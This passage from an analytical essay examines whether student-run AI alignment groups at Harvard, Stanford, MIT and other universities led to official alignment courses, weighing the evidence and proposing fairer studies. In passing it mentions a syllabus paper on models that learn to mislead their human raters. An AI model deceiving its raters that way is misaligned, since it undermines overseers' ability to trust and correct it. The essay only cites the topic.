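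The dates also suggest that public attention played a part. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Official alignment courses then began at Utah and Princeton in autumn 2023, at Toronto that winter and at Stanford in spring 2024, all within about eight months. Departments usually plan at least a term ahead, so this is roughly when courses prompted by ChatGPT would have appeared. The influence of local student groups doesn't easily explain why four such different universities started courses at almost the same time. The publicity probably helped student groups grow too, so groups and courses could both have become more common without either affecting the other.

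A university might also have both a student group and an official course because the same funder was interested in both. In *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023), one of the two instructors of a philosophy seminar thanks Open Philanthropy for a course-development grant. Open Philanthropy also paid to develop Daniel Brown's course at Utah, and it supported student groups, including the one at Berkeley.

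Finally, some professors work on alignment for AI companies, as Barak does at OpenAI. Grosse works on Anthropic's alignment science team, though it's unclear from his biography whether he joined before he taught the Toronto course. Such a job gives a professor current material and guest speakers.

Students may still have influenced the courses at Toronto, Princeton or Utah. These courses seem to have started with faculty, since no earlier student-led version has been found, but syllabuses seldom explain why a course exists.

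### Three levels of evidence

It helps to sort the evidence into three levels.

| Level | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The instructor or department says that student teaching was a reason for the course | A note in the syllabus, a departmental announcement, an interview, or a course proposal that cites the student class |
| Traced | People, materials or demonstrated demand passed from the student teaching to the official course | A former student teacher on the course staff, matching syllabuses, or a group's attendance figures attached to the proposal |
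| Order only | The student teaching came first, and nothing else connects the two | Dated announcements, catalogues or timetables |

The best evidence that student teaching led to the official course is an acknowledgement from someone involved in the decision to offer it. Students who say they inspired a course may be right, but they may not know what the professor was already planning. Professors can also, out of generosity, credit a group whose members did little more than enrol.

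A famous paper that appears in both syllabuses is weak evidence that the official course drew on the student one. MAIA and Henderson both chose the same paper on models that learn to mislead their raters, and nobody has suggested that one copied the other. A shared but unusual sequence of topics, or a shared exercise found nowhere else, would be much stronger evidence. Student demand is evidence of influence only if the department knew about it before deciding. For example, 200 applications to a free fellowship can't have influenced the decision if no professor saw the figure.

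Where student groups are common, the fact that students taught alignment first is only weak evidence that they prompted the official course. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that students prompted a particular course. If they did, student teaching must have come first. If they didn't, it may have come first anyway, say at three-quarters of the universities likely to teach alignment. Learning that students taught first then raises the chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), which is 25 percent. If only 37 percent of those universities had a student group, the share the Seeding Initiative found among the top 100 in the United States, the chance would rise to about 40 percent. The 20 percent and three-quarters figures are invented, but order alone would rarely make anyone confident.

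At Berkeley, for example, students led a class on effective altruism in spring 2015 and again in 2016, and in autumn 2018 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. The student class came first, but Russell was already one of the best-known academics warning that people might lose control of AI, so he probably didn't need a student class to interest him in the subject.

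### Harvard

Alexander Davies, then an undergraduate, founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022. His machine learning research had led him to arguments that powerful AI might endanger humanity. He told The Harvard Crimson that he was trying to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had".

The group grew quickly. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports more than 230 applications for the introductory fellowship that the Harvard and MIT groups ran in autumn 2022. About 130 people enrolled, in 13 weekly sections, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term. Students applied before ChatGPT was released, so its release can't explain their early interest. By about spring 2023, the Harvard group had 35 members, some of them from MIT, and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship.

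Barak's course came more than three years after the group began. The title of the head teaching fellow's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* makes this order clear.

Barak described his plans in *Call for suggestions*, a post from summer 2025. He expected the format to resemble that of his earlier course on the foundations of deep learning, and wanted about 80 percent of the material to be technical. He likes to learn something from every course he teaches, and this one would give him an excuse to study recent research he wouldn't otherwise get to. He wrote that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and didn't intend to adopt another curriculum wholesale. He didn't mention the student group in that post or in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, where he referred students to two of his own essays on AI safety.

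The course's formal title, which begins "Topics in Foundations of ML", fits this account. Harvard's *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning* gives almost the same title as another name for Barak's earlier seminar. He seems to have added alignment to a kind of course he already taught, which he could have done without any pressure from students.

After Barak announced his plans, someone who had graduated that spring recommended *AI 2027* and METR's study of how long a task AI can complete. An applicant for the class also recommended the METR study. Chooi, Siwek and Wang discuss both works in their notes on the first lecture. The recommendations may have influenced the readings, but Barak could easily have picked both works himself, since they were among the most widely discussed writing on AI that year.

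There is no sign that anyone moved from teaching in the student group to teaching the course. Doctoral students would have been the most likely to do so, since they made up most of the fellowship's facilitators in 2022 and some could still have been at Harvard three years later. None of the organisers named in the 2022 update was on the course staff in 2025, but the update doesn't list all the facilitators.

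The best-documented connection between the student group and the official course is that Chooi, one of the group's organisers, enrolled in it. His two co-authors give other reasons for their interest. Siwek had read a book called *The Alignment Problem* over the summer, and Wang was impressed by AI's progress in competition mathematics and programming. Three students are too few to show what drew the rest of the class, but their accounts suggest that a full classroom doesn't necessarily result from a student group's work. The many responses to the interest form can't explain the course's origin either, because Barak was already planning it.

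The only evidence that student teaching led to Harvard's course is that the student teaching came first. The group could still have contributed in ways that left no record, perhaps by making the subject familiar to Barak's colleagues. Barak could clear up much of this by saying when he first heard of the group and whether it affected his decision.

### Stanford

Stanford's student group dates from the same spring. In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi describes how the university's effective altruism group ran a reading group on alignment and then split off a separate organisation, Stanford AI Alignment. The plan for 2022–23 was to introduce the subject to many students, run reading groups for those who were interested, and help the most promising find jobs in the field. Mukobi estimated that four organisers working ten hours a week could support 64 reading-group participants and 20 core members.

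The organisers planned to advise members on which existing classes to take and to form study groups around those classes. Their plan didn't include a credit course. But in June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the group had diverged significantly from some of its original plans, so it may have tried to start a course.

If student teaching led to CS 120, the obvious candidate is STS 10SI, because Stanford uses numbers ending in SI for student-initiated courses and CS 120 was once numbered STS 10. Repeated searches have found no public record of STS 10SI, but this is only weak evidence that it never existed. Stanford's course bulletins for 2022–23 and 2023–24 should show whether it did, and would probably name the faculty sponsor. If Edwards or Luby sponsored a student class and then advised Lamparth on his, the evidence would qualify as "traced".

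The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's description of STS 10 is weak evidence that the course had a student-led forerunner. It mentions group discussions alongside lectures, readings and quizzes, whereas Stanford's autumn 2024 overview of CS 120 mentions a final project and no group discussions. Discussion is the main activity of a student fellowship, but many seminars use it too.

Lamparth very probably knew that students were already teaching alignment when he first taught the course in spring 2024. The people involved knew each other. Mukobi lists a paper written with Lamparth, Reuel and three others that a workshop accepted in 2023. Mukobi had also hoped to attach the student group to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, partly to benefit from their reputations, and Lamparth later held posts at both.

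Knowing about the group doesn't mean he built on its work. His older Stanford biography names the three professors who advised him, but no students. The course also matches his own interests. According to Stanford, he researched interpretability and robustness, two of the three topics CS 120 emphasises. At least one other member of staff was interested in the subject too, since Stanford has a separate engineering course on aligning superintelligence.

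The evidence at Stanford therefore also shows only that the student teaching came before the official course, though the joint paper makes student influence a little more plausible than at Harvard. A former member of the group could probably say quickly whether Lamparth had seen its syllabus.

### Active groups without an official course

Georgia Tech is a useful comparison because its student group started in 2022, like Harvard's and Stanford's, and has won faculty support, but no official alignment course has followed. It is too early to count this as a failure, since Harvard's course took more than three years to appear, but it shows that even a strong group can wait several years.

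The UBC group is younger and made little progress with faculty, so its lack of a course is less surprising. At MIT, MAIA was teaching alignment well before the spring 2026 course that the university lists, but no document connects MAIA's teaching to that course.

The table below brings the cases together.

| University | Student teaching | Official course | Outcome for the student teaching | Evidence that it led to the official course |
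|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Since spring 2022 | Autumn 2025 and 2026 | Parallel | Order only |
| Stanford | Since spring 2022 | Since spring 2024 | Probably parallel | Order only, plus a paper by the group's founder and the course's creator |
| MIT | Since 2022 | Spring 2026 | Parallel | Order only |
| ENS, France | Volunteers from EffiSciences, some probably students | Turing Seminar, since 2022 | The volunteers taught the accredited course themselves | Traced, by the teachers' own account |
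| Berkeley | An undated DeCal and a student fellowship | Autumn 2018, and a staff-led reading group in spring 2026 | Parallel, if still running | None, since the DeCal has no known date |
| Toronto | A group that existed by 2025 | Winter 2024 | Probably parallel | None, since the group may be newer than the course |
| Princeton | Unknown | Autumn 2023 and spring 2025 | Unknown | None |
| Utah | Unknown | Autumn 2023 | Unknown | None, and a grant paid for the course's development |
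| Georgia Tech | Since 2022 | None known | Parallel | Does not apply |
| UBC | Since autumn 2024 | None known | Parallel | Does not apply |
| Penn | Until late 2024, with a revival planned for 2026 | None known | Ended, and may restart | Does not apply |

No course in the table has an acknowledgement from its instructor or department that student teaching led to it. The French seminar has the best evidence of a direct connection, but its main teacher had already graduated, so we can infer little from it about what a typical student group can achieve.

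### How successful organisers shape the record

Most available accounts of student groups come from the people who ran them, and people are more likely to write when things have gone well. When a group loses its last organiser, there is usually nobody left to explain what went wrong.

Selective publication can make official courses seem much more common than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 student groups, ten are followed by an official course. If half of those ten publish an account and only one in 20 of the others does, about five accounts will come from groups that were followed by a course and four or five from groups that weren't. A reader of these accounts would think a group had about an even chance of being followed by a course, when the true figure was one in ten.

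Organisers can be candid about their mistakes. The Harvard and MIT organisers reported losing more than half of their fellows and admitted that retention at MIT had been poor. But they wrote at the end of a term of rapid growth, and their post also advertised jobs at the organisation that would support both groups. The Crimson's article is more independent, but most of what it reports about the group's purpose comes from the founders.

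Organisers also have good reason to claim credit for an official course, since it would impress funders and new members. Yet apart from EffiSciences, no group seems to have publicly claimed that its teaching led to one. This is some evidence that student teaching is not a common cause of official courses.

Professors' accounts have the opposite bias and tend to leave out students' influence. Course pages need to list meeting times and grading policies, but not who suggested the course. A professor might have started a course after talking with students and never written that down. The Princeton instructors publicly thanked their funder, but people are generally more careful to thank someone who gave them money than someone who suggested an idea.

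### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would start from a list of universities chosen in advance, such as the top 100 in the United States, rather than from courses that happen to have websites. For each university, researchers would record when student teaching started and stopped, when the first official course ran, and which staff had already published on alignment, received grants for it or worked for AI companies. They could then compare universities that looked similar before the student teaching began.

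The researchers should also interview professors at universities without an official course. Some may have rejected a student proposal, and others may have wanted to teach the subject but had no time. Rejected proposals would be especially informative because they would show how often students ask for a course.

A student group sometimes collapses because one organiser graduates, which has little to do with faculty interest. If official courses appeared less often after such collapses than at similar universities where the group continued, that would be fairly good evidence that student teaching makes them more likely.

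An experiment is also possible in principle. Chin and Rodskog are trying to start groups at 36 leading universities and colleges that lack one. If they could help only half of them in the first year, they could choose that half at random. But suppose 5 percent of universities would start an official course within three years without a group, and 15 percent with one. With 18 universities in each half, that would be about one course in the half without groups and about three in the half with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A reliable test would need roughly 140 universities in each half. With only 36 in total, it would be better to measure outcomes that happen sooner and more often, such as a professor agreeing to sponsor a class or giving a guest lecture.

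An easier way to improve the evidence on future courses is to ask about their origins while they are being planned. After Harvard's first year, the head teaching fellow wrote that conversations with people hoping to start similar courses elsewhere had already begun. Coefficient Giving's offer of help with such courses included a form, which it could use to ask who first suggested the course and whether students were already teaching the subject there. That would record the answers before anyone knew which courses would succeed.
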